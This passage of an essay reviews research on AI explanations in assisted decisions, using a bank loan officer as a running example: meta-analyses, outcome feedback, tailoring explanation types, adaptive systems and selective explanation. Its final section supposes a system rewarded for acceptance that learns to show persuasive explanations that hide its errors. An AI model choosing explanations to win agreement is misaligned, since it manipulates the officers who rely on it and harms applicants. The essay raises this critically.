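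The ranking also changed between the 2024 analysis and the one two years later, which covered more articles. Feature attributions rose from last place to first, while counterfactuals fell from a close second to last. Neither analysis found a significant difference between the types.

The categories are also broad. Haag grouped counterfactuals with "anchors", which are rules for what could change without altering the AI's answer. For the loan officer, an anchor might be that the system would predict default at any income below €45,000, as long as the late payments remain. A counterfactual is nearly the opposite, because it describes what would change the prediction.

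Even true counterfactuals differ in whether they give a single point ("for a loan of €12,000") or a range ("for any loan up to €12,000"). *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and Festor, 2026) found that ranges improved people's understanding of the AI more than single points did. An average for "counterfactuals" therefore depends on how many studies used each kind.

Haag's three types did not include written rationales or alternative advice. The analysis therefore does not test the pattern in Jiang, Kahai and Yang's field experiment, where rationales suited unsure users better than alternatives did.

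### Doing better than the person or the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of a wider range of research, covering 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64. The meta-analysis also used a harder standard, comparing the combination with whichever of the two was better alone. By that standard the combination did worse by 0.23 (interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no human-AI synergy.

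The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were more accurate, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study, both with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
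| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging whether to trust themselves or the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, have little basis for overruling the AI's prediction.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to synergy. They propose that researchers give these less attention and study how to divide work between people and AI instead. Their test of explanations is weaker than Haag's main comparison, because they compared experiments that used explanations with experiments that did not, and those could differ in many other ways. Haag compared groups within the same experiment that differed only in whether they saw an explanation.

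They also suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on other features of the experiment, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this. That is a reason to be cautious about their proposal, because if explanations help in some conditions and harm in others, researchers need to study those conditions more closely.

### Explanations with and without feedback

One such condition may be outcome feedback, which means telling people the right answer after each decision. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the Vaccaro analysis and found that only ten had provided this feedback. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no way for participants to discover when the AI was wrong.

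| Conditions with explanations | Effect sizes | Synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When people saw explanations but got no feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. With feedback, they seemed to do better than either alone, but the interval includes zero, so there may have been no synergy. The evidence that results differ with and without feedback is stronger. Berger and colleagues estimate a 97% probability that, when people have explanations, feedback goes with higher synergy. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

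They suggest that feedback lets people learn how reliable an explanation is. A loan officer who sees the system cite "short trading history" against twenty applicants, and learns the outcome each time, can discover that this reason is reliable for restaurants but not for bakeries. An officer who never learns the outcomes can't judge the twentieth explanation any better than the first.

This comparison is between studies, though, so it cannot show that feedback caused the difference. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to get feedback or go without it. The 24 effect sizes with both feedback and explanations come from four papers, which may have had other advantages. In one of them, by Bansal and colleagues, people and the AI were about equally good, and on beer reviews they did better together than either did alone, with only a recommendation and a confidence score from the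 AI.

Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such differences by adding the other factors from the Vaccaro analysis to their model, one at a time. The estimated effect of feedback stayed positive in every version. This makes a single confounding factor less likely, but the four papers may share several features that together explain the result. A proper test would randomly assign people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither.

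Feedback is also harder to give in a bank than in a laboratory, because the outcome of a loan may not be known for years and a refused loan has no outcome.

### Could opposite effects cancel out?

An average effect of zero is consistent with cognitive fit theory, because good and bad fits between explanation and task may cancel out. Differences between users could cancel out in the same way. Suppose that seeing similar cases helps new loan officers, who remember few cases of their own, but distracts experienced ones, and that a feature attribution helps experienced officers, who can check the factors, but misleads new ones. The table illustrates this with invented changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with advice without an explanation.

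| | Similar cases | Feature attribution |
|---|---|---|
| New officers | +2 | −2 |
| Experienced officers | −2 | +2 |
| Average, with equal numbers of each | 0 | 0 |

A bank that gave each group the right type of explanation would raise everyone's accuracy by 2 points, about twice the average gain that Haag's estimate implies for these officers, while giving each group the wrong type would lower it by 2 points. But if an experiment reported only the averages, its readers would conclude that neither type works and that the choice between them doesn't matter.

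The null result for type is therefore consistent with matching, but it doesn't support matching, because the averages would also be zero if neither type had any effect on anyone.

The two possibilities do make different predictions about a collection of experiments. If matching matters, results should vary between experiments by more than chance, because the effects cancel exactly only when the groups are equal in size. If four in five participants were new officers, similar cases would appear to help by 1.2 points and feature attributions to harm by the same amount. An experiment with mostly experienced officers would show the reverse.

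The effect of explanations varies across studies, but the variation doesn't settle whether the type of explanation matters. Haag estimated that about half of the variation in the added gain from explanations reflected real differences between studies. When the five most unusual of the 68 estimates were removed, that share fell to 15%. This could mean that explanations have much the same small effect nearly everywhere. But removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, and those five may include the cases where an explanation suited its users unusually well or badly.

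*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* gives some direct evidence that opposite effects on different users can average out. Clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Seeing the AI's estimate cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7, and adding explanations reduced it slightly further, but not significantly. Some clinicians got better with explanations while others got worse. Some variation like this would occur by chance even if explanations had no effect. But chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because the clinicians who improved tended to say that the explanations had helped.

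### What would a test of matching look like?

To detect the pattern in the table, researchers would measure officers' knowledge before showing them any advice, randomly assign the two types of explanation within each knowledge group, and compare the results across groups. They would also need a third set of officers who receive advice without an explanation, to test whether either type is better than none. Enough of the advice would have to be wrong for researchers to tell whether officers were judging it better or just agreeing with it more often.

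The number of participants needed depends on the pattern to be detected. With a standard deviation of 10 points, about 200 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the full reversal in the table. If similar cases instead raised new officers' accuracy by 2 points and no other combination had any effect, the same chance of detecting the difference would require about 3,100 people. Many experiments are large enough to detect a complete reversal if researchers test for one, but very few are large enough to detect the smaller effect, which seems at least as plausible.

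Researchers have run too few experiments of this kind for a meta-analysis to pool. Haag had planned to test whether the effect of explanations depended on users' knowledge of AI, but too few studies had measured that knowledge. The larger analysis had the same problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many of the field's contradictory results come from differences in what participants knew, but it reports that most studies don't describe participants' expertise in enough detail to check this. It proposes repeating existing experiments with different groups of users.

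One exception is the experiment by Jiang, Kahai and Yang, which measured users' uncertainty and compared several types of explanation. Another is a pair of studies by Cau and Spano, on loans and job candidates, which compared types while accounting for how much people enjoy thinking. But the traits that are easiest to record may not be the ones that matter. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) questions whether characteristics such as age, gender and personality are a sound basis for choosing explanations.

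The meta-analyses also excluded some of the most relevant evidence. Schemmer et al. and Haag both left out experiments in which the same person tried several displays, because people improve with practice and carry over what they learned from one display to the next. This keeps those effects out of the pooled averages, but researchers have to show one person several types of explanation to find out whether that person does better with one than another. Showing the types in random order, over enough decisions, would control for much of the practice effect.

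### Did participants have enough information to decide well?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) raise a different criticism, about the experiments that all these analyses draw on. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, they argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best one. Participants need to know their options, how the researchers will score their choices, and enough about the cases and the AI to estimate the chance of each outcome.

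Suppose participants learn that a loan system is right 80% of the time, both for people who will default and for people who will repay, and it predicts that an applicant will default. If half of all applicants default, the system flags 40 of the 50 defaulters in every 100 applicants and 10 of the 50 who would repay, so 80% of its default predictions are right. If only 10 in 100 default, it flags 8 of them and 18 of the other 90, so 31% of its default predictions are right. Participants who don't know how common default is can't tell how likely the prediction is to be right. To choose sensibly, they also need to know whether a bad loan costs more than a wrongful refusal.

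Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their standard applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as over-reliance. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only seven did so in every condition. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged decisions by a different rule from the one they used to pay participants. Someone paid a flat fee, for instance, has no stated reason to prefer one kind of mistake to another.

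The criticism doesn't affect comparisons between randomly assigned groups. If people with explanations accept more wrong advice than people without them, the explanations caused the difference, whatever the participants knew. Haag's estimate of 0.09 still holds for the same reason. The criticism does weaken the further claim that people relied on the AI irrationally. It also changes how to read the lack of synergy in the Vaccaro analysis. People scored below the better partner, but many may have had no way to know which partner was better.

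Hullman and colleagues argue that withholding this information from participants in an experiment doesn't recreate the situation of real loan officers, even though officers often lack it too. Officers bring their own goals and years of experience with defaults, while participants have to guess what the researchers have in mind. Their guesses differ, which adds noise to the results and makes any real difference between explanation types harder to detect.

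Hullman and colleagues also recommend calculating, before an experiment begins, how well an ideal reader could do with each display. This would help to interpret a null result for explanation type. If even an ideal reader could not use the €12,000 counterfactual to tell a right prediction from a wrong one, its failure to improve accuracy reflects the display and is not evidence about the people reading it. If an ideal reader of five similar cases would gain 6 points and real officers gain none, the cases contain useful information that the officers are not using, so a clearer layout or training might help.

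## Can a system choose the right explanation for each user?

Even if new loan officers do better with similar cases and experienced ones with feature attributions, the bank's system still has to work out which kind of officer is using it. The task has four steps:

1. Estimate what the user knows about the case and how sure they are.
2. Estimate how reliable the advice is.
3. Choose an explanation, or decide to show none.
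4. Find out whether the decision was right, and adjust later choices.

Researchers have worked on every step, but the adaptive systems they have tested on people mostly choose how much help to give and rarely choose which type of explanation to show.

### Estimating what the user knows

The simplest method is to ask users how confident they are, but this misses people who are confidently wrong. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, a rationale helped these people most. The table sorts the medical students into quarters, once by the confidence of their first answers and once by their accuracy. It shows the rationale's net effect on final accuracy, in percentage points, when the AI is right 73% of the time.

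| Quarter of students | Sorted by confidence | Sorted by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | +2.7 | +3.1 |
| Second | +1.9 | +5.3 |
| Third | +3.4 | +1.7 |
| Highest | +4.5 | +0.4 |

A system that showed rationales only to the less confident half would leave out the students who gained more. Accuracy would have been a better guide, but a system can measure it only on cases with known answers. (Khanna and colleagues report a net loss of 2.0 points for the most accurate quarter, although the effects they measured work out to a gain of 0.4.)

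Designers can also ask for the user's answer before showing any advice, but the answer doesn't show whether the user knew or guessed. It also reveals little about how they treat advice when the AI gives the same answer. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of assistance that adapts to users' trust, people worked through 30 problems, and some participants had an AI that was right 71% of the time. That AI would be wrong on about nine of the 30 problems, and only errors that differ from the user's first answer can reveal over-reliance. If the user had already given the same wrong answer on three of the nine, six would remain, and a single decision would change the estimated rate of over-reliance by 17 percentage points.

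Inferring uncertainty from behaviour requires no extra questions. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) lists signals researchers have used to estimate reliance, including how fast people accept a suggestion, how long they look at it and how much their confidence changes afterwards. All of these are ambiguous. For example, an officer who accepts a prediction in two seconds may have expected it or may be tired. Personality questionnaires don't help much either. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a person's rate of over-reliance was stable during the study but only marginally correlated with personality.

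A more direct method is to test people. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) did this in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, using "probe questions" on which the AI deliberately gives wrong advice. In their first experiment, 147 people had 20 minutes to treat as many imaginary aliens as possible by solving logic puzzles. After two easy probes, about six minutes into the task, a statistical model could distinguish the more over-reliant half of people from the less over-reliant half with 92% accuracy. Adding response times, overall reliance on the AI and personality did not improve the model's accuracy.

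That 92% is probably optimistic. Each person saw only one of four kinds of probe, so the figure for the best kind comes from roughly 37 people. Swaroop and colleagues also appear to have calculated each person's over-reliance from the whole first half of the session, including the probes. If so, the probes were part of the measure they were used to predict.

A bank could not give officers wrong advice about a real applicant, but it could test them by mixing in old applications with known outcomes and giving wrong advice on some of those. The tests would show how readily an officer defers to the AI, but not how much the officer knows about bakeries, because an officer might reject wrong advice out of either knowledge or stubbornness.

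### Choosing by the AI's uncertainty

A system can measure its own uncertainty more easily than the user's. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose using the system's uncertainty to choose the explanation.

| Model uncertainty | What the system shows |
|---|---|
| High epistemic | No ordinary explanation, only that the AI has too little relevant data |
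| Low epistemic, high aleatoric | A counterfactual |
| Low epistemic, low aleatoric | A feature attribution |

The reasoning depends on how close the baker is to a case with a different outcome. If very similar bakeries sometimes repay and sometimes default, the system can find a counterfactual that differs only slightly from the baker's case, but feature attributions tend to be unstable. If defaulting bakeries look very different from those that repay, the counterfactual would require large changes, but the attribution is likely to be stable.

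Zhu and colleagues measure stability by comparing a case *x* with others very close to it. If φ(*x*) is the list of attributions for *x*, they calculate

*L*(*x*) = the largest value of ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x*′)‖ ÷ ‖*x* − *x*′‖ among nearby cases *x*′.

A high *L* means two nearly identical bakers could get very different bar charts. On the datasets the researchers tested, higher aleatoric uncertainty went with less stable attributions and closer counterfactuals, as they expected.

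A close counterfactual may still be of little use. Where outcomes depend largely on chance, a slightly smaller loan might lower the predicted risk of default from 51% to 49%, which would flip the prediction even though the baker is hardly more likely to repay.

The row for high epistemic uncertainty has more support. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, altered the inputs to several kinds of model by adding noise, removing values or shuffling them between cases. They then checked whether the explanation still ranked the details in the same order, using

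ρ = 1 − 6Σ*D*² ÷ (*d*(*d*² − 1)),

where *d* is the number of details and *D* is how many places each one moved. An unchanged ranking scores 1. If a small alteration swaps the first and last of four details, the score falls to −0.8.

Across data on wine, beans, rice and proteins, explanations became less stable and less faithful to the model's actual calculation as epistemic uncertainty rose. A test on photographs of tomato leaves gave similar results. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that when uncertainty is high, a system could use a slower, more thorough explanation method or postpone the explanation. The slower method may describe the calculation better, but it can't make up for training data that included too few bakeries.

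Both teams tested explanations on datasets, not on people. Zhu and colleagues cite the finding by Jiang, Kahai and Yang that users' epistemic uncertainty matters, but their own method uses only the model's. It would show the same explanation to an officer who knows bakeries well and to one who has never assessed a bakery.

### Hiding doubtful advice from people who over-rely

Swaroop and colleagues used their probes to decide when each person should see the AI's advice and explanation. The more over-reliant half saw both when the AI was sure and neither when it was unsure. The others nearly always saw both immediately, except on easy puzzles where the AI was sure, when they had to answer before seeing either.

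In the first experiment, over-reliant people with this policy scored 4 points above the AI's accuracy, while those who always saw the advice immediately scored 3 points below it. The difference was only borderline significant (p = .07). In a second experiment, which introduced the policy after two probes, the policy raised over-reliant people's accuracy compared with the alternatives but made no difference for people who were not over-reliant.

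These results depend on the generous assumption that the simulated AI was unsure whenever its advice was entirely wrong and sure whenever its advice was at least partly right. For over-reliant people, the policy therefore removed the advice most likely to mislead them. A real system would also hide some good advice and show some confident mistakes, so its benefit would probably be smaller.

### Anticipating the user's mistake

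An explanation can also address what the user is likely to get wrong. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. In the contrastive version, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

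To find the likely mistake, the researchers trained a model on choices other people had made without help. A second model, trained on an expert's choices, identified where the two exercises differed, and a language model described the difference.

Participants answered five questions without help, then 14 with their assigned kind of help, then five more without it. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time, while unaided people were right about 30% of the time. The table shows participants' scores on the last five questions, adjusted for their scores on the first five, and how often they followed wrong advice.

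| Help | Correct afterwards | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary rationale | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the likely mistake | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the user's own first answer | 43% | 59% |

People who saw the likely mistake learned more than those who saw an ordinary rationale, by about 0.4 of a question out of five (p = .02). The researchers did not test whether the gain lasted. The comparison with a random exercise better tests whether anticipating the mistake matters, but it was only borderline significant (p = .09).

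None of the differences in over-reliance was significant. When the AI chose the wrong exercise, the one it was contrasted with was usually even worse, so a convincing comparison still led people to a wrong answer. Contrasts might expose more errors if the alternative were sometimes right.

Using the user's own first answer as the contrast didn't lead to more learning than using the predicted mistake, even though it should have been ideal. People in the group that answered first also felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI. Asking users to answer first may therefore have drawbacks even when the system uses the answer well.

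The explanations were tailored to a likely human mistake, but everyone shown the same character saw the same explanation, because the model predicted the average person's choice rather than each individual's. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that personal models might teach people more, since participants' choices varied widely. The benefits also varied between people. With the predicted contrast, those who scored high on open-minded thinking got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

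### Letting users ask for what they need

A system can let users ask for what they need instead of predicting it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants decided first on their own, then again after seeing the AI's prediction.

One group had a dashboard of explanations, while others had a conversational assistant with the same explanation methods, including feature attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for trying different applicant details. One version of the assistant used a language model so that people could ask questions in their own words and get fluent replies.

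Conversation slightly improved people's understanding of the AI and their trust in it, compared with the dashboard. But people clearly over-relied on the AI with both, and the language model made this worse. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel they understand a system better than they do. An officer who asks a question and gets a plausible answer may feel they have checked the prediction when they have only heard more in its favour.

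Studies of explanation through dialogue have had mixed results. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which dialogue improved appropriate reliance compared with fixed explanations, and other research in which it led people to follow wrong advice. Users also have to know what to ask, and the experiments behind the Explanation Navigator suggest that many don't notice when an explanation fails to answer their question.

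### Learning which help works

A system can also use past decisions to learn which kind of help to give. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) first gave 142 people randomly chosen forms of help with the exercise task. The four forms included a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and help only on request.

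They then used reinforcement learning, a method that finds which actions lead to the most reward. For each situation *s* and form of help *a*, it estimates a value

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = the average of *r* + γ × (the highest *Q* available at the next decision).

Here *r* is the immediate reward, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The situation included the person's knowledge of the task, how much they enjoyed thinking and how unsure the AI was. The reward could be a right answer, a better score on a later test without help, or both. The system then gives the help with the highest estimated value in the current situation.

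In two tests, with 316 and 964 people, the version trained for accuracy led to more accurate decisions than any other kind of support. Harvard's engineering school reports that people and the AI together often did better than either alone. This is some of the best evidence that adapting help to the situation can improve decisions. But the system varied only how much people saw, so the tests don't show whether adapting the type of explanation would also help.

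The version trained for learning was less successful. People learned more from it than from the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only if they got less enjoyment from thinking. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this partly to a weak training signal. Each decision yields a reward for accuracy, while learning is measured only in the final test.

In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025) learn a separate policy for choosing decision support for each person. Their tool, Modiste, uses contextual bandits, a method that tries different forms of support and gradually favours those that have worked in similar cases. They report that personal policies were useful when people benefited from support at all.

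However, one person provides little data. Suppose an explanation raises an officer's accuracy from 70% to 75%. The bank would need about 1,250 decisions with the explanation, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting a rise from 70% to 90% would take only about 60 of each. A bandit algorithm can start favouring an explanation sooner, but it risks favouring the wrong one. For small effects, the system would also have to use data from similar officers.

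The officer also changes while the system is learning about them. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues found signs that people who had always received immediate advice learned to use it differently from people who had seen a mixture. What a system learns about an officer this month may therefore partly reflect the help it gave last month.

### What would selective explanation gain?

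Khanna and colleagues used their results to estimate the value of explaining only some advice. For each policy, they combined the rationale's effect when the AI was right with its effect when the AI was wrong:

gain = 0.73 × (effect when right) + 0.27 × (effect when wrong).

Explaining everything improves accuracy by 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points. That is 52% of the 6.3-point gain in a hypothetical best case, where the system explains its advice only when the advice is right. Explaining only confident advice achieves 70% of that gain, and explaining only to less competent doctors achieves 75%.

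These figures are misleading because they give the gain for each *explained* decision. The confidence policy explains 52% of decisions and the competence policy covers half the doctors, but the calculation applies each policy's gain to every decision. The best case has the same problem, since the AI is right only 73% of the time. The table corrects for this.

| What the system explains | Share of decisions explained | Gain when explained | Published share of best value | Gain over all decisions | Corrected share |
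|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 3.3 | 52% | 3.3 | 72% |
| Confident advice only | 52% | 4.4 | 70% | 2.3 | 50% |
| Advice to less competent doctors only | 50% | 4.7 | 75% | 2.4 | 51% |
| Right advice only (impossible in practice) | 73% | 6.3 | 100% | 4.6 | 100% |

After the correction, explaining everything does best of the three realistic policies. If explanations add 3.3 points overall and 4.4 points on the confident half, they add about 2 points on the other half, which the selective policy gives up. It could do better only by withholding explanations where they do harm on average. Only students who were accurate but unsure had a net loss, of about 0.7 points. If they made a quarter of the decisions, withholding the rationale from them would add less than 0.2 points overall.

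The simulation makes other strong assumptions. To convert accuracy into money, Khanna and colleagues assume that AI assists 500 million diagnoses a year and that each error costs $11,000. They apply the behaviour of students at one Chinese medical school to all of those diagnoses, and they treat measuring a doctor's competence as free. They also assume that doctors under a selective policy would respond to unexplained advice as the students did. But none of the students worked under such a policy, and a doctor who noticed that explanations appeared only with confident advice might take a missing one as a warning.

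Selecting by confidence hardly helped to separate right advice from wrong, because the AI was right 74.4% of the time on confident cases and 73.4% overall. Selective explanation would be more attractive if there were a better signal of the AI's errors, or if the mistakes that explanations cause were more serious than those they prevent.

### Objections to choosing for the user

One objection to explaining selectively is that people should not have to act on advice without knowing the reasons. Khanna and colleagues accept that explanations help with audits, appeals and detecting bias, but argue that rules such as the European Union's AI Act should allow systems to explain selectively. The passage they quote requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret the system's output", which doesn't clearly require an explanation with every recommendation.

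A bank could answer much of this objection by storing a full explanation of every prediction and choosing only what the officer sees first. The officer could open the rest before making a final decision, and the baker could get the full explanation for an appeal. But hiding reasons behind a button still affects who reads them. In the reinforcement learning study, people who enjoyed thinking less were unlikely to ask for help when it was available only on request.

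Another risk is that the system misjudges the user. Suppose the right type of explanation raises an officer's accuracy by 2 points and the wrong type lowers it by 2. If the system chooses correctly with probability *c*, the average gain is

2*c* − 2(1 − *c*) = 4*c* − 2.

The average gain is 1.7 points if the system chooses correctly 92% of the time, but only 0.4 if it does so 60% of the time. If the wrong type of explanation loses 6 points instead, the system must choose correctly more than 75% of the time to produce any average gain. It could limit the losses by using a standard display when its confidence about the user is low, and by letting officers change what they see.

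Estimating competence also means monitoring people at work, which Khanna and colleagues say would require changes to privacy rules. An officer might reasonably worry that a score meant for choosing explanations would end up in a performance review. The bank could withhold the scores from managers, or it could adapt explanations only to the application and the AI's uncertainty, which requires no record of the officer.

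The hardest objection to answer is that if the bank rewards the system whenever officers accept its predictions, it will learn to persuade them. In the earlier imaginary example, where the AI is right 80% of the time, the system would learn to show the explanation that persuades officers instead of the one that reveals errors.

| | Predictions accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 66% | 66% |
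| Persuasive explanation | 76% | 72% |
| Error-revealing explanation | 60% | 72% |

A system trained to maximise how often users accept its advice would choose the persuasive explanation and rank the error-revealing one last. Training it on users' satisfaction could have a similar effect. In the experiment on contrastive explanations, people who felt more connected to the AI followed wrong advice more often (a correlation of 0.22). People who enjoyed the task more also followed wrong advice more often, but the correlation was weaker (0.10).

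Rewarding accuracy is better, but it would not distinguish between the two explanations in the table. To do that, the bank would have to decide how much worse it is to refuse a sound applicant than to make a bad loan, and reward the system accordingly.
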